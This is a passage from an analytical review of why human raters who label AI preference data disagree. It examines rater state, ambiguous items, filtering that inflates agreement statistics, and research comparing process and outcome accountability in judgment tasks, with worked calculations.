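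| Ambiguous item | A question leaves out the country whose law applies | Many labels per item, before and after someone adds the missing detail |
| Changing state | A rater becomes exhausted during a long shift | Repeats at different times, with records of hours, breaks and earlier items |
| Unstable preference | A rater has no settled view of two similar greetings | Repeats, rewordings and reversed order while she is rested, plus a "no preference" option |
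| Difference of values | One rater puts privacy first, another puts open information first | Stable answers across repeats and rewordings from raters who understand the instructions in the same way |

Having raters label the same items again helps to separate slips, changes in a rater's state and unstable preferences from causes that persist, but it can't separate unclear instructions from differences in values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency. Someone has to ask her what she thinks the word means. Her employer can then correct a misunderstanding, but a difference in values is not the same kind of problem.

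Existing data rarely let us separate random error from differences in values or scoring habits. Li and colleagues found that AI safety models predicted harm scores better after adapting to the individual rater. Some of the variation must therefore be stable, because random slips can't be predicted from a person's other answers. But a rater who scores everything high would also be predictable, whatever her values are.

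The conditions under which raters work can also affect their labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used one company to label English and coding tasks and another to label tasks in other languages. The first company's raters more often expressed strong preferences, while the second's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, or that the other-language tasks were easier and produced more similar answers. Telling these explanations apart would require both companies to label the same items.

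### Labels without a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels do not reflect a preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions had little connection with their earlier answers to the same questions. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters could do the same when scoring a reply they have no opinion about.

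In 44 cases in PRISM, a person gave clearly different scores to exactly the same reply. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning labels that reflect no preference, and 14 as preferences that the rater had made up on the spot.

The researchers' explanation for the inconsistency is an interpretation of the data. They called a case a non-attitude mainly if they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. But a rater's scores would look much the same if she was inattentive, or if she compared the greeting with different replies she had just read each time. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

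Rater inconsistency may also distort harm labels. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

These effects are large, but they don't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will rarely give the same item two scores 15 points apart, so she may look consistent however carelessly she works. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favour severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the reward model. The case for testing raters with repeated items is still strong, and it doesn't depend on how they classified the 44 cases.

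### Shifts in the rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, are concerned with raters whose judgment changes under stress. They propose an audit to look for the effects. Their model starts from the usual assumption that a rater chooses between two answers according to how much she values each, but lets those values depend on her state:

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

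Here $r(y \mid s)$ is the value a rater in state $s$ gives to answer $y$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two values into a probability of choosing the first answer. The reward model learns from $\bar p$, the average of this probability over the states raters were in.

Suppose rested raters prefer a warm, reassuring answer to a plain one 40% of the time, and strained raters prefer it 70% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the warm answer wins 55% of comparisons. The reward model then learns to favour the warm answer, which rested raters would usually reject. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would make the 55% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the rested raters' 40%.

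Checking agreement could make the problem worse, because a manager who looked only at agreement would conclude that strain had improved the labels. In this example, two rested raters would agree 52% of the time ($0.4^2 + 0.6^2$), while two strained raters would agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$).

The paper works out mathematically what would happen if such shifts existed, but it offers only a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, with no measurements of its own. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who compare chatbot answers. They suggest that workers may carry strain from one kind of task to the other.

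Their proposed audit looks for signs in the output of publicly available models, such as unusually strong emotional validation. This test seems rather indirect, since a model might also learn such validation from rested raters who like it. Records of working hours and earlier tasks, combined with repeated items, would be much more informative, but outsiders rarely have them.

### Several acceptable answers

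Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, object to pooling labels into a single winner. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. If most raters choose 1957 and the developer keeps only that answer, the data no longer show that 1963 was also defensible.

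To test how common this is, the researchers recruited 20 Malaysians to judge three AI answers to each of 107 prompts about local life and values. Three people judged each answer, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 64.9%. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, the chance that at least two of three raters would accept a given answer would be

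$$0.649^3 + 3 \times 0.649^2 \times 0.351 \approx 0.717$$

and the chance that at least two of the three answers would have a majority would be

$$0.717^3 + 3 \times 0.717^2 \times 0.283 \approx 0.805$$

If raters accepted answers at random, the reported pattern would therefore appear on about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure shows that people accept more than one answer when the task allows it, but not that shared cultural perspectives explain their choices. The raters' written reasons are better evidence for that, because some give coherent local reasons for rejecting a winning answer or accepting a losing one.

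Choosing one winner necessarily discards other acceptable answers, but it is less clear how far this applies to RLHF. A reward model scores every answer, so it can give high scores to both 1957 and 1963 if the labels support both. Information is lost when the developer keeps only the majority's choice, or when training pushes the chatbot towards whichever answer scores slightly higher. Chua and colleagues did not train a model to see how much is lost.

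### What lower disagreement can mean

Developers often remove disagreement deliberately. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement on the remaining 40,476 pairs was 0.890, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large gaps more heavily.

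Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The filter drops the first two ratings and keeps the last three, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second answer. The two raters who clearly preferred the first answer may have misread it or noticed something the others missed.

Keeping only the three closest of five labels can produce perfect agreement among the labels kept, even if the raters haven't read the answers. If five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three must make the same choice. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, especially where there were only three labels to begin with, and Wang and colleagues recruited and checked their raters carefully. But the 0.890 describes only the labels that were kept, so we can't tell from it how consistent the raters were.

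The researchers give two reasons for dropping pairs with large disagreements: the task may have been too subjective, or raters may have overlooked something important. Only the second is an error. The filter raises kappa in both cases, as would a bonus for agreement.

The same problem affects any comparison of outcome and process accountability. If raters paid by results disagree more, they may be making more mistakes, or the raters whose reasoning is graded may agree more because they have all learned to give the reasons their reviewers like. Giving raters the same items twice would reveal those who contradict themselves. If each rater is consistent, the company has to look at the rationales and, where they exist, at trusted answers before it can call the disagreement an error.

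## Laboratory evidence that judging people by results makes their judgments noisier

The most direct evidence comes from a guessing task unrelated to AI. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) reports three experiments in which people read background facts about an individual and estimated the probability that he or she held a particular attitude. Only some of the facts helped predict the attitude. The researchers knew the true attitudes, so they could score the estimates.

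In *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality* (Potter, 1998), people under process accountability expected an interview about how and why they had used particular facts. People under outcome accountability expected to hear how accurate they had been, and knew that the top five performers would win a prize. The researchers promised a control group that its answers would be anonymous and confidential.

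Holding people accountable for outcomes made their probability judgments less accurate and increased scatter, the variation in those judgments that is unrelated to whether the individual being judged really holds the attitude in question. When people were instead accountable for how they reached their judgments, they used more of the facts, which helped only when the facts were relevant.

Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who had to justify their predictions responded more to additional useful information than people who did not, but useless information also weakened their predictions more. Suppose people are asked to predict whether a student supports a petrol tax, and are told her political party and her favourite sport. Those who expect to explain their reasoning may feel that they should use both facts.

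The timing of accountability also matters. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), people read others' answers to a personality test and predicted how those others would behave. Participants who knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than those who found out afterwards, and their confidence better matched their accuracy, so accountability seems to have changed how people read the evidence. A company that asks for rationales only after its raters have finished labelling may not get the same benefit.

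### How scatter enters the score

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the formula for scatter, as part of a method for dividing a judge's error into components. Let $f$ be the stated probability, and let $d$ be 1 if the individual holds the attitude and 0 if not. The mean probability score is the average of $(f-d)^2$, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (It is half the Brier score from the forecasting tournament, which also counted the gap for the opposite outcome.) The score equals

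$$Var(d) + MinVar(f) + Scat(f) + bias^2 - 2\,Cov(f,d)$$

In the table below, $\bar d$ is the share of individuals who hold the attitude and $\bar f$ is the judge's average probability. $\bar f_1$ is her average for individuals who hold the attitude, and $\bar f_0$ is her average for those who do not.

| Term | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $Var(d)$ | $\bar d(1-\bar d)$ | Uncertainty in the questions themselves, which the judge can't influence |
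| $Cov(f,d)$ | $(\bar f_1-\bar f_0)\,Var(d)$ | How well she separates individuals who hold the attitude from those who don't |
| $MinVar(f)$ | $(\bar f_1-\bar f_0)^2\,Var(d)$ | The least variation in her answers that would produce this separation |
| $Scat(f)$ | $Var(f)-MinVar(f)$ | The rest of the variation in her answers |
| $bias^2$ | $(\bar f-\bar d)^2$ | A general tendency to answer too high or too low |

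Suppose half of the individuals hold the attitude. Two judges both give an average of 60% to those who hold it and 40% to those who don't. Neither judge is biased, the covariance is 0.05 and the minimum variance is 0.01. If the first judge has a scatter of 0.02 and the second a scatter of 0.05, their scores are

$$0.25 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0 - 0.10 = 0.18$$

$$0.25 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0 - 0.10 = 0.21$$

The scores differ by 0.03, exactly the difference in scatter. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% would score 0.25. The first judge beats that by 0.07 and the second by only 0.04, so the extra scatter cancels a little under half of the advantage the second judge's knowledge would otherwise give.

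Yates demonstrated the method on 38 students and faculty members who gave probabilities for 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them, so $Var(d)$ was 0.228 for everyone. The table shows rounded values of the other components for three of the forecasters.

| Forecaster | MinVar(f) | Scat(f) | bias² | 2Cov(f,d) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.127 | 0.176 |
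| Near the middle | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.243 |
| Worst | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.014 | −0.034 | 0.369 |

(For the best forecaster, Yates prints the total variance, 0.051, in the place of the minimum variance. The figure of 0.018 follows from the gap between the forecaster's two averages, and the sum only works with it.)

The best forecaster had about six times as much scatter as the one near the middle, who hardly ever gave an extreme probability. The best forecaster won because he was much better at telling which home teams would win. Low scatter does not by itself show skill, since two of the 38 people had no scatter simply because they gave the same probability for every game.

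Yates paid nobody, yet people also differed widely in scatter, so a small group in an experiment on incentives could have high scatter by chance.

### Scatter that comes from good judgment

Even a judge who uses her information perfectly will have some scatter in her answers. Suppose half of the individuals hold the attitude and she correctly identifies whether someone holds it 65% of the time. She honestly answers 65% when she thinks an individual holds it and 35% when she thinks they don't. Her score is 0.228 and her scatter is about 0.02. She could remove the scatter by always answering 50%, but her score would worsen to 0.25.

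Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rewrites the formula to show why a forecaster should not simply minimize variation:

$$(\sigma_f-\sigma_d)^2 + 2\big(\sigma_f\sigma_d - Cov(f,d)\big) + bias^2$$

Here $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations of the probabilities and the outcomes. None of the three terms can be negative, so a perfect score requires all of them to be zero. The probabilities must therefore vary exactly as much as the outcomes do.

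A perfect forecaster meets that condition, but it would be a mistake for anyone else to aim for it. The judge who is right 65% of the time could match the variation in the outcomes only by answering 100% or 0% every time. Her first term would fall to zero, but her score would worsen from 0.228 to 0.35 because she would be completely wrong about roughly a third of the individuals. Her scatter would rise from 0.02 to 0.23, although she would know no more than before.

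An increase in scatter can therefore mean that people have started to react to irrelevant facts, are answering more erratically, or are exaggerating what they know. Scatter can also increase while judgments improve overall, if people get better at separating the two groups. Such an improvement is unlikely in the experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, because accuracy fell as well.

### From scatter to disagreement between raters

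Unlike noise, scatter is variation across different items, within one person's judgments. More of it lowers agreement between raters only if their errors differ.

Suppose two judges have the same averages, $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_0$, and the same scatter. The average squared gap between their answers about the same individual is then

$$2 \times Scat(f) \times (1-r)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two judges' deviations from those averages. If $r$ is 0, a scatter of 0.02 produces a typical gap of 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.04), and a scatter of 0.05 produces a typical gap of about 32 points. But if the second pair of judges overreact to the same irrelevant facts, so that $r$ is 0.8, their typical gap is only about 14 points. They have more than twice the scatter of the first pair and still agree more closely.

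The same caution applies to intra-rater variability, because the formula doesn't require anyone to judge the same individual twice. If a judge always gives a higher probability to people from large cities, and city life has nothing to do with the attitude, her judgments have scatter even though she would give the same answers next month.

Higher scatter under outcome accountability is therefore some reason to expect noisier labels, but it doesn't measure label noise. The argument is strongest where raters work alone and have no obvious shared cue to overreact to, and weaker for chatbot answers, where every rater can see length and a confident tone.

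### Explanations for the effect

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews psychologists' proposed explanations. One is that a demand for accurate judgments gives people no guidance on how to make them, whereas people who expect questions about their method have to think about using one. The same argument appears in debates about health care, where learning that too few patients recovered doesn't tell a clinician what to change.

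An experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) shows how judging people by results could make their judgments noisier. The experimenters gave people an explicit rule for a task in which no rule could be right every time. People who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow the rule, and looked for a better one. Patil and colleagues count this in favour of outcome accountability, since such a search sometimes leads to a better method. But the search can also make people's judgments less consistent.

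Suppose the rule gives the right answer in 70% of cases. If two people always follow it, each is right 70% of the time and they always agree. Now suppose each departs from the rule on a fifth of the cases, chosen independently and without extra insight. Each is then right 62% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3$), but they agree on only 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Accuracy has fallen by 8 percentage points and agreement by 32.

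The other explanation is stress. People under outcome accountability may worry so much about the result that their thinking becomes rigid, while people under process accountability know they are safe as long as they can defend their method. This explanation is plausible for judges who believe luck partly determines their results.

Rigid thinking is an odd explanation for noise, though, because a rigid judge would presumably apply the same rule to every case, making her answers easy to predict. She could still have high scatter if her rule relied on an irrelevant fact, but only a judge who keeps trying new methods for lack of guidance would contradict herself on repeated items.

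Potter mentions a study that bears more directly on consistency. Hagafors and Brehmer (1983) found that having to justify judgments can make people weigh the available information more consistently. This supports the explanation based on guidance, but it concerns the benefits of justification rather than the harm of being judged by results.

### The prize for the top five

The outcome groups also faced a pressure that had less to do with accountability than with the type of reward. A prize for the top five performers rewards an exceptional score, but a decent score earns no more than a terrible one.

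Suppose the judge who is right 65% of the time answers questions about 20 people and needs a score of 0.15 or lower to reach the top five. If she honestly answers 65% or 35%, she must be right about at least 19 people, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. If she answers 100% or 0%, she needs only 17 right answers, and her chance rises to about 4%. Exaggerating makes her about twenty times as likely to reach the top five, but it also makes her average score much worse and multiplies her scatter.

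People can feel this pressure without doing the calculation. In the basketball study, Yates found that people tended to answer close to 50% when they thought they knew little about the teams. Someone who wants a prize can see that a row of 50% answers won't win it, so she may follow a hunch instead.

Paying each person for their own score would not create this incentive. The probability score is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. They lose that reason for honesty when only the top few scorers earn anything. Competition may therefore have caused some of the scatter that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found. If so, the effect would carry over to a labelling company that pays its highest-ranked raters a bonus, but not to one that pays every rater for her own accuracy.

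### People who rate other people

Studies of performance appraisal are somewhat closer to labelling, because participants give scores rather than probabilities. In *The social context of accountability*, a Virginia Tech thesis, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on how they justified their ratings, which resembles process accountability. Others expected a reward that depended on how closely their ratings matched the true scores, which is outcome accountability. Half of the participants also learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively.

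Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave more negative ratings and made larger elevation errors. Elevation error is the difference between a rater's overall average and the true average, and is called an error of level in a noise audit. If the true scores average 5 and a rater's scores average 4, her elevation error is one point, even if she ranked every aspect of the performance correctly.

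The results did not support the predictions that accountability would lead raters who had not heard the supervisor's opinion to think in more complex ways and to judge the separate dimensions of performance more accurately. The one encouraging finding, which was unexpected, was that hearing the supervisor's opinion did not reduce the complexity of raters' thinking when they faced both kinds of accountability.

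The thesis offers little support for the idea that rewarding accuracy makes ratings noisier. Its clearest result is about conformity, which would make ratings more biased but quite possibly more consistent.

In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 undergraduates watch videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates in two sessions over two weeks. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by choosing how many good and bad scenes to show. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate. But they also showed a similar kind of conformity, giving more favourable ratings than the other students when the researchers said that earlier ratings of the subordinates had been too low.

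The first result is good evidence for written rationales, since the researchers controlled the right answers. It doesn't show that process accountability is better than outcome accountability, because the students in the comparison group weren't accountable at all. The second result should worry a company that grades rationales. If raters know that the reviewer finds them too strict about medical questions, having to justify each label could make them more lenient.

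Both experiments used simulated work, and evidence from real workplaces is scarce. According to *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), no earlier field experiment had tested whether accountability reduces discrimination at work, although people commonly recommend it for that purpose.

### When justification drives groups apart

Raters who try to please the same reviewer tend to agree more, but having to justify their ratings to different people can make them agree less. *Do the Right Thing* (*Marketing Science*, 1999) describes an experiment with professional staff from several advertising agencies. The participants first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The researchers varied how informative the data were and whether participants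 expected to be accountable for their predictions.

Accountability made account managers and research staff rely more on the data and creative staff rely on it less. According to the paper, this is because people favour the style of judgment that their part of the organization respects. Research supervisors want numbers, while people in the creative department value empathy and personal judgment.

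Suppose a researcher and a creative employee both privately expect an advertisement to score 8 out of 10, but the research data suggest 4. If each gives equal weight to her own opinion and the data, both predict 6. If accountability leads the researcher to weight the data at 70% and the creative employee to weight them at 30%, they predict 5.2 and 6.8. They then disagree even if each applies her own method consistently.

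Accountability also made participants more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. Colleagues whose judgments differ more, and who are more confident in them, will find it harder to reach a consensus.

This is strong evidence that asking for reasons does not always make people agree, and unlike most studies in this field, it used professionals doing a version of their own work. Labelling offers a fairly close parallel. A doctor and a lawyer who both grade a chatbot's advice may each write the rationale that her own profession would admire. If one reviewer grades both rationales by a published standard, they have less reason to diverge. The experiment compared accountable people with unaccountable ones, so it does not show how either of them would respond to payment by results.

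### The objection of Patil and colleagues

Patil and colleagues question whether laboratory studies have compared process and outcome accountability fairly. They first object that most experiments left the standards for process accountability vague. Participants knew that someone would ask about their reasoning, but not what that person would consider good reasoning. People in this position look for a method that almost anyone would accept, which makes them thorough and even-handed. Participants under outcome accountability, by contrast, usually knew what a good result was, such as a match with the true value or with an expert's judgment.

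In real organizations, employees generally know which methods their managers approve of. They can satisfy process accountability by following the approved method, even if the method is poor. Potter had made a related complaint in 1998, that experimenters seldom told people exactly what they would have to justify. (In her own experiment, process accountability led to worse solutions.)

The other complaint is that the two kinds of accountability may convey different levels of respect. An interview about a participant's reasoning may suggest that the researchers value what she thinks, while a bonus for accuracy, with nobody to talk to, does not. Patil and colleagues name the study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates among those with this imbalance. They also cite an ongoing literature review by Vieider and Tetlock, according to which changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation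 into a demand. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of these signals on judgment were still largely untested, so this alternative explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

The objection about vague standards weakens claims about accuracy more than claims about noise. Raters who share a detailed checklist will probably agree more, even if the checklist is bad. Patil and colleagues describe process accountability as a way to reduce variation in decisions, at the risk of preserving poor practices. Vague process standards also can't explain why judgments would vary more in an outcome group than in an anonymous control group, because neither group has process standards.

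The imbalance in respect is harder to dismiss. It offers another reason for a gap between the interviewed group and the group competing for a prize, and the design of the 1996 experiments can't rule it out. It seems less convincing as an explanation for a gap between the outcome group and the control group, since the chance to win a prize is hardly more insulting than anonymity. (That comparison has a different weakness. The control group was anonymous as well as unaccountable, and Potter notes that being identifiable affects people's effort by itself.)

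The mixture of payment and respect may reflect real workplaces. In a study that Patil and colleagues report, managers favoured outcome accountability more strongly for people they distrusted, so workers paid by results may often sense distrust along with the incentive. Separating the two still matters for choosing a remedy, because if distrust causes the noise, a company could keep paying by results and improve how it treats its raters, which would be cheaper than grading thousands of rationales.

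Despite the objection, the finding that outcome accountability increases scatter is still good evidence that one version of it, a contest with later feedback and no conversation, made people worse at a guessing task. It is much weaker evidence about results-based evaluation in general, especially since other studies, including *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, have found opposite or null effects. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on process and outcome accountability, Sluga stresses the need for replication. A useful replication would give both groups equally friendly interviews, one about their methods and the other about their results, and would pay people in the outcome group for their own scores instead of their rank.

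## Tasks and settings where judging people by results helps

Answering for results seems to worsen people's judgment in some tasks but not others. In the three experiments of *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability only in simple tasks. Later researchers have had trouble finding even that advantage, and in a long forecasting tournament, people who answered for results did better than those who answered for their process.

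### Cues that add up and cues that combine

De Langhe's 2011 dissertation, *Contingencies*, describes the three experiments in detail. In the first, 131 students predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly customers, on a scale from 0 to 8. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. After each of 120 predictions, the student saw the phone's "actual" popularity, which came from a formula. As in the experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, students under process accountability expected an interview about their methods.

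For some of the students, the features simply added up:

$$\text{popularity} = 1 + 3c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3 + \text{random error}$$

Each $c$ is 1 if the phone has a certain feature, such as being red, and 0 if it doesn't. The first feature is always worth 3 points. For the other students, de Langhe took the sum without the random error, called $s$ here, and changed the formula to

$$\text{popularity} = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}(s-4)^2 + \text{random error}$$

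Ignoring the random error, a phone with none of the features now scores 1, and adding the first feature raises the score to 7. A phone with only the second and third features also scores 7, but adding the first feature lowers the score to 1. Whether the first feature is good or bad therefore depends on the other two.

Labelling includes both kinds of task. A rater who scores summaries of news articles may give points for correct facts, full coverage and plain language, each of which improves a summary regardless of the others. In medical answers, an exact dose makes an answer better if the user has given the patient's age and weight, but worse if the patient might be a small child. Many safety labels are of this second kind, since the same detail can be harmless in one request and dangerous in another.

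Students under process accountability made smaller errors than those under outcome accountability when the features added up, but de Langhe found no reliable difference when the features had to be read in combination. He got the same pattern when he repeated the comparison with 87 students and slightly different formulas. The typical error in the additive task was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a third experiment, with 86 students and only an additive task, the typical errors were 1.38 and 1.71, respectively.

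De Langhe's explanation is that people can learn such a task in two ways. They can work out what each feature is worth and add up the values, or they can remember earlier phones and compare the new one with them. Expecting to explain their method encourages people to work out the values, which helps only if a phone's value is the sum of its features' values, but it does little to help them use memory.

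The lack of a difference in the harder task is weaker evidence for outcome accountability than it looks. A student who gave every phone the average popularity would have had an error of about 2.33 in the first experiment and 3.43 in the second, even without the random error in the formula. The students' errors averaged 2.35 and 3.41. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, who had to discover the average first and did improve over the session. But both groups had learned so little that neither had much chance to do better than the other.

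### Differences between people under each kind of accountability

In the second experiment, de Langhe also gave the students a test of abstract reasoning. In the additive task, process accountability reduced errors among students with low scores but not among those with high scores. Reasoning ability predicted accuracy under outcome accountability but hardly predicted it under process accountability. The third experiment gave a similar result for how rational the students considered their own way of thinking.

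This matters for inter-rater variability because a company's raters also differ in ability. If being held accountable for their method brings weaker raters up to the level of stronger ones, the group will probably agree more. Consistent with this, the students' errors varied less under process accountability. In the additive task of the second experiment, the standard deviation of errors across students was 0.51 under outcome accountability and 0.37 under process accountability. In the third experiment, the figures were 0.56 and 0.47. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they measure how much students differed in accuracy, which is not quite the same as how much their answers to the same question differed.

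De Langhe's third experiment came closer to measuring consistency. He worked out the additive rule that best described each student's later training predictions, then used it to predict her answers for phones she had never seen. A good fit means she was still applying the same rule. The fit was better under process accountability for students who considered themselves less rational thinkers, but the kind of accountability made no reliable difference for the others.

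### Later experiments with smaller effects or none

Sluga repeated the third experiment at the same university with the same accountability instructions, after de Langhe had reviewed the materials. The process group was again more accurate, but the effect was about half as large, and its range of plausible values included zero. The process group also knew slightly more about which features mattered and took less than half a second longer per prediction.

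In another version of the task, Sluga made two of the four features useless. If having to explain themselves leads people to give weight to irrelevant facts, as earlier experiments on prediction suggest, the useless features should have hurt the process group more. Sluga found no evidence of this. People's confidence also matched their accuracy about equally well in both groups, whereas Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found an advantage for process accountability. (As Sluga points out, their participants had to answer for the probabilities themselves, while his had to answer only for the predictions.)

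Sluga's dissertation hints at a few tasks that might suit outcome accountability. Preliminary results suggested that people who answer for results adapt faster when the best strategy is to ignore some of the information. Sluga also expected them to do better at insight problems, where people get stuck because they have framed the problem wrongly. Results on one type of word puzzle gave some support for this, but the results across three experiments were mixed.

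Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested process accountability in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin estimated how poisonous imaginary insects were from four visible features, such as leg length. Participants had to multiply the features rather than add them. They got feedback on 250 training judgments, and one group had to justify a random 20 of these in writing. Their chance of winning a €50 voucher depended on how closely another person could reproduce their judgment from their reasons. A second group stated how much each feature had contributed, and a control group did neither. The second experiment used an additive task with 110 people in Basel and compared only justification with no justification.

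Justification didn't make people more accurate in either experiment, nor did it change the proportion who relied on rules rather than memory. Unusually for this field, the researchers also measured consistency. After training, everyone judged 15 new insects four times without feedback, and the researchers calculated how well each person's four sets of answers correlated. The data were about 14 times as likely if justification had no effect on consistency as if it had one in the first experiment, and about 5 times as likely in the second.

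This is the most direct evidence so far on intra-rater variability, and it does not support the idea that asking people for reasons makes them more self-consistent. However, nobody had to justify their judgments during the final round, so the experiments tested only whether earlier justifications had a lasting effect. Hoffmann and colleagues also paid everyone for accuracy on every judgment, with a bonus for good performance at the end of training, so the experiments tested the effect of adding justification to an existing outcome-based incentive.

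Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a gap because outcome accountability makes people worse, not because process accountability makes them better. That is possible, but their experiments can't confirm it because no group worked without pay for accuracy. Private payment for each answer may also feel different from having an audience inspect one's results.

The results are discouraging for companies that want to identify good raters by reading their rationales. Two people who didn't know who had written the rationales graded a sample of them on how much each would help someone reach the same judgment. The grades were almost unrelated to the writers' accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.16 in the two experiments.

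### The forecasting tournament

Laboratory participants usually work under an incentive for about an hour, which gives them little time to learn from results. Chang and colleagues studied forecasters who had ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015, and could change their forecasts until each question closed. Most were highly educated, and 39% had taken part the year before.

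The researchers gave all these forecasters the same 90-minute training before assigning them to a kind of accountability. The training included advice on how to find comparable past events, when to update a forecast and how to review mistakes. The outcome group therefore had the same advice as the process group, but was free to ignore it.

The part of the process score that didn't come from reviewers measured four habits:

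- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links she put in her justifications
- how many news stories she opened on the tournament's website
- how many explanatory comments she wrote

Chang and colleagues gave the four equal weight and scaled the result so that the lowest forecaster got 0 points and the highest got 50, half the maximum process score. Forecasters knew roughly how the scoring worked but not which habits counted. The process group received process feedback every month, along with examples of good justifications. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month, and could see their ranking. The hybrid group got both.

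| | Outcome | Hybrid | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the averaged forecasts (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Readers who changed their forecast after seeing a justification | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

The first row shows the accuracy of the average forecast in each group. The differences between groups were much smaller for individual forecasters. The Brier score of a forecaster in the process group was worse by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers measured error as the plain distance between forecast and event, this difference was no longer statistically reliable. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

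The advantage of outcome accountability also appeared only on later questions. On early ones, individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate. Chang and colleagues think that people who answer for their process stick to approved methods, while people who answer for results experiment until they find something better. The same search for a better rule made people less accurate in the experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, but the forecasters had many more chances to find out whether a new method worked.

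Forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate in all three groups, so it isn't obvious why the process group fell behind. Part of the reason may be that a habit can go with accuracy without causing it. In earlier years, people who opened many news stories were probably curious about the question, but someone who opens them for points may not read them closely. Not telling forecasters which habits counted would have limited this problem, but anyone could guess that activity would help.

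Process accountability has the advantage in the second row of the table. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading a justification from the process group, and across all groups 85% of changes made the forecast more accurate. The forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group the writer came from. If raters read each other's rationales before labelling, process accountability might make them agree more without making their labels worse.

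Chang and colleagues also compared the outcome group with people who had no accountability, whose averaged forecasts scored a much worse 0.41. That gap is poor evidence that accountability helps, because the researchers recruited the unaccountable group separately, mainly through media coverage and with fewer entry requirements, rather than assigning people at random from the same pool.

### What an averaged forecast hides

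The accuracy of a group's average is weak evidence of how consistent its members are, because averaging cancels out most of their individual noise. Suppose each forecaster's answers have independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of 100 forecasters would have noise of only 2 points. If a new incentive doubled everyone's noise to 40 points, the average's noise would still be only 4 points. With two raters per item, which is closer to normal labelling, the same change would raise the average's noise from about 14 points to 28.

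Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on accuracy and the usefulness of justifications, not on how far forecasters in the same group disagreed. The standard deviations they report, 0.25 for the outcome group and 0.21 for the process group, show how much the accuracy of the averaged forecast varied from question to question.

Their results do contain an indirect clue. For a question with two possible answers, the Brier scores of individuals and of their average are related exactly:

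$$\text{average individual score} = \text{score of the averaged forecast} + 2 \times \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

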